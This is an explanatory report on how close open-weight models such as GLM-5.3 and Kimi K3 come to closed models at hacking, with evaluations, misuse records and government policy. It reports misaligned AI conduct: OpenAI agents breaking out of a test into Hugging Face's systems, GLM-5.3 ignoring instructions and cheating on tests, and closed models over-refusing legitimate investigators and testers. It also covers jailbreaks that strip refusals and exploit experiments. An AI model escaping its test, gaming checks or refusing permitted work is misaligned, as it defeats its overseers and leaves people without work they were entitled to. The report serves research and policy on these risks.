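The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of leading models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In the first, models attempted 70 separate tasks, such as attacking a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. AISI rated 18 of the tasks as suitable for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and 8 as needing at least ten years' experience. The other 44 fell in between.

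Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attacker started with access to the network and had to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

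AISI has fewer networks than separate tasks, so it treats the network result as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks a hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. The simulated network had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so a model that finished all 32 steps might still fail against a well-protected company.

Together, the tests show a lag of four to seven months behind closed models, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar skills without the safeguards. It warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5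 made in April.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though V4-Pro didn't get as far on the network as GLM-5.2.

The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's hacking skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and tested the closed models with their external safeguards switched off, so refusals had less effect on the comparison.

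| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | no score | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Hacking puzzles | about 32% | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards working exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. GLM-5.2 achieved little more than half the score of the best publicly available closed models, and well under half that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations.

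### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI sent GLM-5.2 thirty requests for help with attacks, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose. The model refused most of them. Publicly known jailbreaks were of little use to an attacker because they tended to make the model's answers less detailed. But the model refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI gave it without an openly malicious purpose.

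The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could be used for good or harm, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

The two evaluations are compatible if GLM-5.2 refuses mainly when users say they intend harm, which attackers have no reason to do. A model that refuses based on the type of task, as Opus 4.7 seems to, is harder to fool but also refuses legitimate security staff.

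CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but did not check whether the answers were accurate. CAISI treats its figures as a lower bound on misuse because anyone running the weights can remove the refusals.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week hold

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from post-training, the training that follows the initial training on general text. Z.ai says on the Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* that as it increased this training, hacking skill "developed faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

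Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's exploit scores within two months through further training, without a new base model. Another well-funded group could have tried similar training on GLM-5.2's public weights. This makes it harder to share the reassurance that OpenAI drew from its tests of gpt-oss, in which extra training hardly improved the model's hacking.

Z.ai's own figures show GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models at finding flaws and well behind them at exploiting them.

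| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards an exploit | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 40.0% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved in six hours, of 869 | 39 | 130 | 70 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 ranked first on CyberGym, but this means little because every model in the table scored between 77% and 85%. Scores differed much more on the two exploit tests. GLM-5.3 beat Opus 4.8 on both, but solved fewer than half as many ExploitGym tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol.

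Its 54.4% on ExploitBench is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough, because CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 was three points lower than Z.ai's. Still, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an open model had come close to it on this test. This partly answers the question AISI left open in July.

Selected security partners first tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and opened the API, and it published the weights on 28 August. thenote.app's *GLM-5.3 is here* says that subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan and users of its programming tool, ZCode, had the model before the API opened. If so, ordinary customers were already using GLM-5.3 while Z.ai withheld the weights, and withholding them would have prevented copying and tampering but not all misuse.

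Z.ai later published GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

### Independent tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Between the two GLM releases, Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the strongest open model in tests of hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone first gave it access.

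K3 was much weaker at the hardest part of exploit writing. The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable closed models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while K3 achieved it for none, even though its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

Several organisations tested GLM-5.3 after its release. CAISI assessed it in September and called it the most capable open model for hacking (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

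The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model, though still behind the leading closed ones. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes some of this as cheating. An attacker might tolerate this behaviour, but it is a drawback for a company that wants to run the model on its own systems.

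Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude with its safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result. But the result fits with CAISI's and SaferAI's findings on GLM-5.2, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model can also help defenders.

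In October, Barry and Jaeho Lee ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models on Epoch's index of hacking tests. It matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch had estimated a lag of four months in general ability. The hacking lag is also at the long end of AISI's range for GLM-5.2, but the two organisations used different tests, so the comparison doesn't show that the lag grew over the summer.

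### Firefox attacks for $1,000 each

Benchmarks usually involve old flaws or simulated computers, but Epoch AI also tried GLM-5.3 on current software in everyday use. Mozilla develops the Firefox browser in public, so its security fixes are visible before users receive them in an update. During this period, called the patch gap, attackers can study a fix to learn about the flaw and use it against people whose browsers still have it.

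Exploiting the gap used to take a lot of skill and time, or special access to a closed model. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to do this. The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each time, it produced a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

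Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing once everything was in place. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including early trials and building a realistic test environment. A lone beginner therefore would not get the first exploit for $1,000, but a criminal group could spread the initial cost over many attacks or sell what it had built.

The attacks on the newest versions also needed a second flaw that Mozilla did not yet know about. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make later attacks harder. The researchers spent about as much on attacking Chrome and failed. They think the attack might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open model.

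No company hosting GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, blocked any of this work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but otherwise did what a real attacker would do. The experiment is therefore as much evidence about weak external safeguards as about open weights. Z.ai could have blocked the work on its own API, but an attacker could then have continued with the downloaded weights.

Keeping source code secret offers only partial protection. Ament and colleagues note that Anthropic has used Mythos to work back from Microsoft's Windows updates to the flaws they fixed, even though Windows' code is not public. They advise software makers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to ship them sooner. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, but this is still slower than GLM-5.3's two days.

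### The Hugging Face breach

The best-known defensive use of a GLM model came in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate what the agents had done because guardrails stopped leading American models from helping. The closed models probably refused because an investigator's questions about a real attack look much like an attacker's.

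Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued from this that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. If defenders everywhere can download a capable model, they can examine their own software and respond to break-ins without asking anyone's permission.

SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that attackers can adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, which locks victims' files and demands payment, can change its methods in a week, but a hospital needs longer.

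Epoch's experiment supports Papadatos on timing. Even Mozilla was too slow to close the gap, though it updates its browser far more often than a hospital replaces its software. But Mozilla can also use such a model to find flaws, perhaps before anyone publishes a fix. Ament and colleagues don't claim that open models favour either attack or defence overall, and the Firefox results can't settle the question because they measured only attack.

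The Hugging Face case is stronger evidence against blanket refusals than against closed models. A closed provider that had already verified Hugging Face's identity could have switched off refusals for its investigators. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that offer this kind of access to their strongest hacking models. Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But a victim must already be in a programme when an attack begins, and small organisations may never get in.

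Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an "open shield" and said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. Reports disagree on how serious the flaws were. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) says 1,097 were of medium to high severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical or high.

Z.ai made these discoveries before it released GLM-5.3, so they did not depend on public weights. The company also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers and launched OpenVuln, a scanning service described in *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). It could provide both services without releasing the weights. Public weights let users scan private code in-house and give them a tool that no provider can withdraw in an emergency. Hugging Face needed such a tool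 in the summer, but GLM-5.2 was good enough, so the incident is not by itself a reason to release a model with much stronger exploit skills.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI issued a framework that covers only open models near the frontier (Tse et al.). Its central proposal is that developers should set a lower threshold for dangerous capability when they plan to release the weights.

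A closed developer's threshold can apply to the model as customers will use it, with filters and monitoring in place, while an open developer's has to account for the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights by retraining them. Whether a release is acceptable then depends on the settings in which people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together outweigh the fourth. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable later, if defences improve.

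The assessment places a model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk that remains | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after others remove the safeguards or retrain the model for harm | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with protective measures by the developer and by sites that host the model | Release in stages or restrict access, for example to vetted researchers |
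| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a set limit in an area such as cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspend or postpone release and reassess |

If a developer discovers only after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, the framework leaves the response to hosting sites and others who work with the model.

Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of staged release but do not say which zone it was in. This matters because staging reduces risk only while it lasts, and afterwards only the built-in safeguards remain. Since these can be removed, Z.ai would need to show that the risk was acceptable without them to justify full publication. The 64% to 100% success rate in Anthropic's tests makes it hard to rely on GLM-5.3's refusals for that justification.

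The framework also doesn't say how much lower the threshold should be for an open model. Two developers could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same model. The authors accept this because developers differ in how much risk they will tolerate.

Another problem is that the framework bases the amount of testing on a model's distance from the closed frontier. It calls for outside audits and the most intensive testing for releases beyond the frontier, but only light measures for those well below it. Yet a model half a year behind the frontier can still attack a browser with 200 million users, and as closed models improve, models "well below the frontier" will be increasingly dangerous. The framework partly guards against this by telling developers to review periodically whether small increases in risk have added up.

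The paper recommends that developers retest a model whenever they change its post-training, even if an earlier version passed. That advice would have been useful for GLM-5.3, because all of its new hacking skill came from such a change.

### What two weeks can achieve

A short delay gives a developer a last chance to correct a model before an irreversible release. Partners may find a jailbreak that more refusal training can block, or a test result alarming enough to stop the release. However, Z.ai announced the length of the delay in advance, which puts pressure on testers to finish on time. Tse and colleagues say that Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, but Z.ai did not say in its announcement what result would have made it wait longer.

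Outside evaluators can learn something useful in that time. UK AISI and CAISI released their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before anyone could download the model. They could run only a selection of their tests and called the results preliminary, but the assessment gave governments and companies an early warning.

The public evidence on GLM-5.3 appeared after its weights were released. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, 20 days after the release, and the Firefox results followed six weeks later. The Firefox study needed a test environment that took time and money to build, so two weeks is probably too short for a similar study unless the evaluators have everything ready beforehand.

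The delay also gives defenders among the selected partners a head start. A project that ships updates every week could use GLM-5.3 to find a flaw, fix it and deliver the fix before the weights became public, but the delay is too short for an organisation that updates its systems a few times a year. A scan in August also would not have removed the danger that Epoch found, because it arises again each time a developer publishes a new fix.

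Z.ai's two-week hold on GLM-5.3's weights was short compared with the existing lag. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview had more than four months between its announcement and the publication of the weights, and the hold made up roughly a tenth of that. Closed developers' programmes can do more because they have no set end date. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic still require for their most capable hacking models.

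If Z.ai had held GLM-5.3 back longer, the delay would have helped only until another developer published an equally capable model. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, about ten weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Shortly before Moonshot's release, Ament and colleagues had said that, based on Moonshot's early results, Kimi K3.1 Pro might be even better at this kind of attack.

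## What misuse of open models has been recorded

The Firefox attacks that GLM-5.3 produced show what an open model can do, but researchers ran them and nobody lost any data. A case counts as recorded misuse of an open model only if there is a real offender, a real victim, and evidence that the offender used an open model. Public records clearly meet these conditions for sexual abuse imagery, but only occasionally for cybercrime.

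| Type of misuse | Best public evidence | Link to open models |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse imagery | Thousands of items that trained analysts have examined | Strong |
| Cybercrime | A small number of analysed attacks | Clear in one state attack, where the model did little |
| Terrorism | Interviews with former members of armed groups | Unclear |
| Biological weapons | A report of suspicious use, and a laboratory trial | None; both involved closed models |

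### Child sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British organisation with legal permission to view and assess child sexual abuse material. Its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of abuse in 2025, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The analysts put 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. AI material is still a small part of what they deal with.

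Making and sharing this material harms people even if no camera was involved. Offenders have trained image models on photographs of known victims. One survivor, whom the IWF calls Olivia, is now in her twenties. Offenders have offered free downloads of models trained on pictures of her abuse as a small child.

The evidence that open models play a large part comes mainly from offenders' forums. IWF analysts who read these forums describe open models as "the tool of choice". Users warn each other that companies running AI services keep records that could identify them, and some forums ban anyone who tries to make abuse imagery with such a service. In December 2025 the analysts found 202 specialised models on a single forum. Casper and colleagues also call modified open image models the most common tools for making this material. The count of 8,029 items covers AI imagery from every kind of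 tool, so it doesn't measure how much open models produced.

The yearly totals are also a poor guide to how fast the problem is growing. The 2025 total was 14% higher than the year before, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), so the number of still images must have fallen:

2024: 8,029 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 7,040 items, of which 13 were videos, leaving about 7,030 images

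2025: 8,029 − 3,443 = 4,586 images

That is a drop of about 35%. Offenders may have switched to video, or the analysts may have searched different places. The number then rose sharply. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* reports 6,310 images for the first half of 2026, against 4,512 for the whole of 2025. The 2025 figure is slightly below the one above, so the two may have been counted differently. These figures cover only what analysts found, and the IWF expects that much more exists on private devices and in encrypted chats, where it cannot look.

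Adults are victims of similar tools. A European watchdog tested nine leading image tools on Hugging Face in 2026, and seven would undress a woman in response to a plain request, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). Only 3% had any moderation. The test measured what the tools would do, but in an earlier case users worked to keep such tools available. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, announced a ban on models that imitate real people. Its users organised to save the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

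All of this concerns image models, which are much smaller than the leading language models. It is good evidence that offenders will use open weights to escape monitoring, but it doesn't show how much criminals gain from a model like Kimi K3.

### Cybercrime

The clearest case of a state using an open language model dates from July 2025. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, analysed a malicious program called LAMEHUG that attackers had emailed to government officials. CERT-UA attributed the program, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. Once on a victim's computer, LAMEHUG sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the same model in which Betley and colleagues had found emergent misalignment. The model replied with commands to collect information about the computer and copy documents,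 and LAMEHUG ran them.

The model added little. A competent programmer could have written the same commands in advance, though commands that change from one run to the next may be harder for antivirus software to recognise. The attackers used the model through Hugging Face's online service instead of running it themselves, so a host could have blocked LAMEHUG's requests, as with a closed model.

A second case was a research prototype that many people briefly mistook for criminal malware. In August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which used gpt-oss-20b to write its attack code. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built it and had uploaded it to a malware-scanning website during testing. The prototype showed that ransomware can use an open-weight model in this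 way, but ESET had not seen it used against anyone.

People also sell models to criminals. Casper and colleagues cite research that found open models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. An offer to sell such a model shows that the seller expects demand, but not that a buyer succeeded in attacking anyone.

These cases are from 2025, and open models have become far better at hacking since then. The cases suggest that attackers were experimenting with open models before the models were very useful to them.

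### Altered models on Hugging Face

People who want an open model without safeguards can download one from which someone else has already removed them. In September 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) presented the first large study of such models, based on 8,608 Hugging Face repositories, and reported that their number was growing. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published by the news site Transformer on 11 November, that by July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed.

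Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that does not refuse requests does not necessarily break that rule, since its maker may have had another purpose. In early October the company removed one model whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Others with similar descriptions stayed up, including some from the same uploader. The makers of one said they had tested it by having it produce working ransomware. Stokel-Walker asked why Hugging Face had removed one model and left the others, but the company did not answer.

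In July 2025, reporters sent Hugging Face links to image models for making sexual deepfakes, including of teenage celebrities. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company took down some of the models but did not ban the most active uploaders. Its executives had written in *Teen Vogue* that responsibility for deepfake pornography "lies with society as a whole".

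The figure of 6,500 measures the supply of models and doesn't show who downloaded them or why. It relies on uploaders' own labels, and one altered model can appear several times in different compressed versions. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards says that most demand is for legitimate research. The developer has an interest in saying so, but Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, agrees that unrestricted models help security staff investigate weaknesses, according to 何 (2026) in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*.

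Woodward still thinks Hugging Face should reconsider what it hosts. He told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could alter a model themselves, but that offering an altered one to everybody is different. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, believes the benefits of these models do not outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, who has studied how models refuse requests, would like a middle ground where people could customise a model without removing every safeguard.

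The models banned from Civitai reappeared on Hugging Face, a large, well-known site that chose to keep them. This shows that stricter hosting has limits, but the models would have been harder to find if Hugging Face had refused them too.

### Terrorism

The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 leading models in 2026 with almost 2,500 requests drawn from real terrorist activity. About a third of the answers would have given an attacker usable help, and open models without their safeguards complied with almost every request, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026). The title claims more than the test showed, because the test measured what models will answer, not what extremists have done.

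A May 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a journal of the US Military Academy's counterterrorism centre, argued that many feared uses of new technology remain hypothetical. It said that terrorists prefer cheap, reliable and easily adapted tools to sophisticated ones.

Two months later Antonia Juelich, a researcher, published evidence from 57 interviews she had conducted with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction in West Africa. Ingram's *The Handler Was the App* summarises one episode, in which a fighter asked an AI app how to jump motorbikes over a trench. The group adapted its bikes, practised and then captured a military base. Juelich (2026) concludes in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that Boko Haram has made AI part of its combat and daily operations.

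This resolves the doubt about whether terrorists use AI at all. It also supports the journal's view that they prefer cheap, easy tools, since a chat app is both. It is weak evidence about open weights because Ingram describes the technology as "frontier AI", and a phone app usually connects to a company's servers. The accounts also come from memory, and the fighters might have worked out the jump without AI.

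### Biology

No public evidence connects an open model to an attempt to make a biological weapon. The nearest recorded case involves a closed model, Claude. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* refers to a revelation in September 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support" biological weapons. That phrase covers anything from reading about a subject to serious preparation.

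A laboratory trial offers better evidence of how much AI helps beginners. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The participants worked alone in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, using harmless materials for tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models.

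| Result | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The groups differed by one person on the main measure, which is no evidence of an effect. The AI group did somewhat better on other measures, with a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and more members reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no benefit and a substantial one.

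The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences, and beginners may not have been able to tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, people using AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, and planned for a large effect. So few people finished that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that AI had no effect.

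Participants in the trial used only closed models (Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's), and the researchers blocked all others. The companies' safety classifiers, which are external safeguards, were off, so in that respect the conditions resembled those of someone running an open model. Since open models trail closed ones by months, the trial is a rough guide to how much the open models of early 2026 might have helped a beginner, but a poor guide to the open models of December 2026 or to the help someone trained in biology might get. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case.

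### Why closed models have a longer record

Some of the most detailed accounts of AI misuse come from developers of closed models, reporting on misuse of their own models. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money. In November it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, which is far more than Qwen did for LAMEHUG.

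Anthropic could make that estimate because it had a record of the attackers' requests. When someone runs an open model privately, investigators usually see only the result, such as a stolen file or a fraudulent email, and can rarely tell from it which model was used, if any.

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face was an accident, not misuse, but it raised the same problem of tracing the source. Hugging Face at first knew that an autonomous AI agent had reached some internal datasets and credentials (SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026)). Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible, Help Net Security reported. If the agent had been an open model on a private server, no developer could have identified the source.

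The number of recorded cases depends on two things:

recorded cases = actual cases × share that someone detects and publishes

The short list of recorded cases for open language models is compatible with very little misuse or a great deal, because nobody knows what share of cases is found. As an invented example, if there were 300 serious cases of misuse with closed models and 300 with open ones, and developers detected and published 30% of the closed cases while investigators traced 1% of the open ones, the record would contain 90 closed cases and 3 open ones. It would contain the same 3 open cases if there had been only 6 and investigators had traced half.

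The abuse forums show that some people choose open models to avoid detection, which suggests that the record understates misuse of these models. But there are reasons to doubt this. Closed models are more capable and need no special hardware, so many criminals may use them despite the risk of losing an account. Boko Haram's fighters seem to have chosen them for convenience. Closed developers decide which cases to publish, and their reports can also serve as evidence that their monitoring works.

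Abuse imagery is the best-documented harm partly because this problem affects it less. The imagery is itself illegal, offenders share it, and a trained analyst can often recognise it without knowing who made it. Help with planning an attack leaves no comparable evidence. The strength of the evidence for each type of misuse partly reflects how visible that misuse is, and is a weaker guide to how common or serious it is.

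### What evidence could reduce the uncertainty

LAMEHUG left unusually good evidence because its code contained the model's name and the instructions sent to it. Investigators could look for similar traces more systematically. A model run at home takes up many gigabytes of disk space, so police who seize a computer could record which models are on it and what the suspect asked them. The tracing tools that Casper and colleagues call for would help connect an altered model to the original release.

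Companies that host open models could publish misuse reports as Anthropic does. These would cover attackers who rent access to a large model because they can't afford to run it. Interviews like Juelich's are another possible source, and they don't require company records. Researchers could ask former fighters or convicted hackers which models they used and what they would have done without them, and so learn something about both open models and marginal risk.

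Experiments can show how serious the risk of misuse is, though not how often misuse happens. Repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with current open models would fill an obvious gap, but it would need more participants. If 6.6% of the internet group succeeded again, a standard calculation suggests that each group would need about 320 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, roughly four times as many as in the 2025 trial.

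Researchers can make testable predictions about rare and extreme events before they happen. In October 2026 the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper, Juelich and two co-authors. In a pre-mortem, researchers imagine that a failure has already happened and consider what led to it. The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major one may occur. Pazzanese (2026) reports in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that the paper also sets out possible steps and warns companies to act now.

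Predictions like these, made before an attack, make it harder for people on either side of the dispute over open weights to claim afterwards that it proves what they always believed. For example, a prediction that attackers would use an altered open model would be publicly shown wrong if investigators traced the attack to a closed service. This test works only if investigators can identify the model, which is hardest when it ran on a private machine. If no attack happens for years, predictions about how the first one will happen will also remain untested.

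## How governments treat open weights

Governments have had little of that evidence when deciding how to treat open models. The United States, the European Union and China all let developers publish weights. The US government leaves open models out of its voluntary safety review, the EU exempts them from some duties unless they are very large, and China promotes them while regulating the services that companies build on them. Each can make rules for developers, hosts and users in its territory, but people there can still download models published elsewhere.

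### The NTIA report

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a study of powerful models with public weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, collected 332 public comments and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The report considered only the marginal risk of open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open models or to rule out restrictions permanently.

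NTIA proposed that government agencies support research, set thresholds for concern and measure how long open models take to match closed ones. The government would then be prepared to restrict access to some models if the risks grew. In its fact sheet, NTIA summarized this as monitoring without restricting the systems available at the time.

The report also pointed out that, under this plan, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had released a dangerous model. GLM-5.3 came close to being such a case. CAISI, which is also part of the Commerce Department, did the monitoring that NTIA wanted, but it published its assessment 20 days after the weights came out, when the findings could still help defenders but could no longer stop the release.

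### The 2026 review and its exemption

President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a frontier model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks as part of the arrangement.

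The executive order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a draft from May had allowed 90 days, and that some in the industry wanted 14. Some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* explains that the order rules out that approach by forbidding any mandatory licence or clearance.

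*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said in August that it would not apply to open models. Other reports describe the exemption differently. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after their release, which might still allow a review beforehand. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) mentions only open models made by US companies. The White House did not plan to publish the text, so outsiders cannot check which description is right. The difference hardly matters for Chinese developers, because they have little reason to volunteer for an American review.

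The White House gave no official reason for the exemption. Its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 had encouraged open models, partly because they might become global standards for business and research. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a few closed companies dominating AI more than it feared Chinese competition. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, partly attributes the exemption to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association to prevent export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models.

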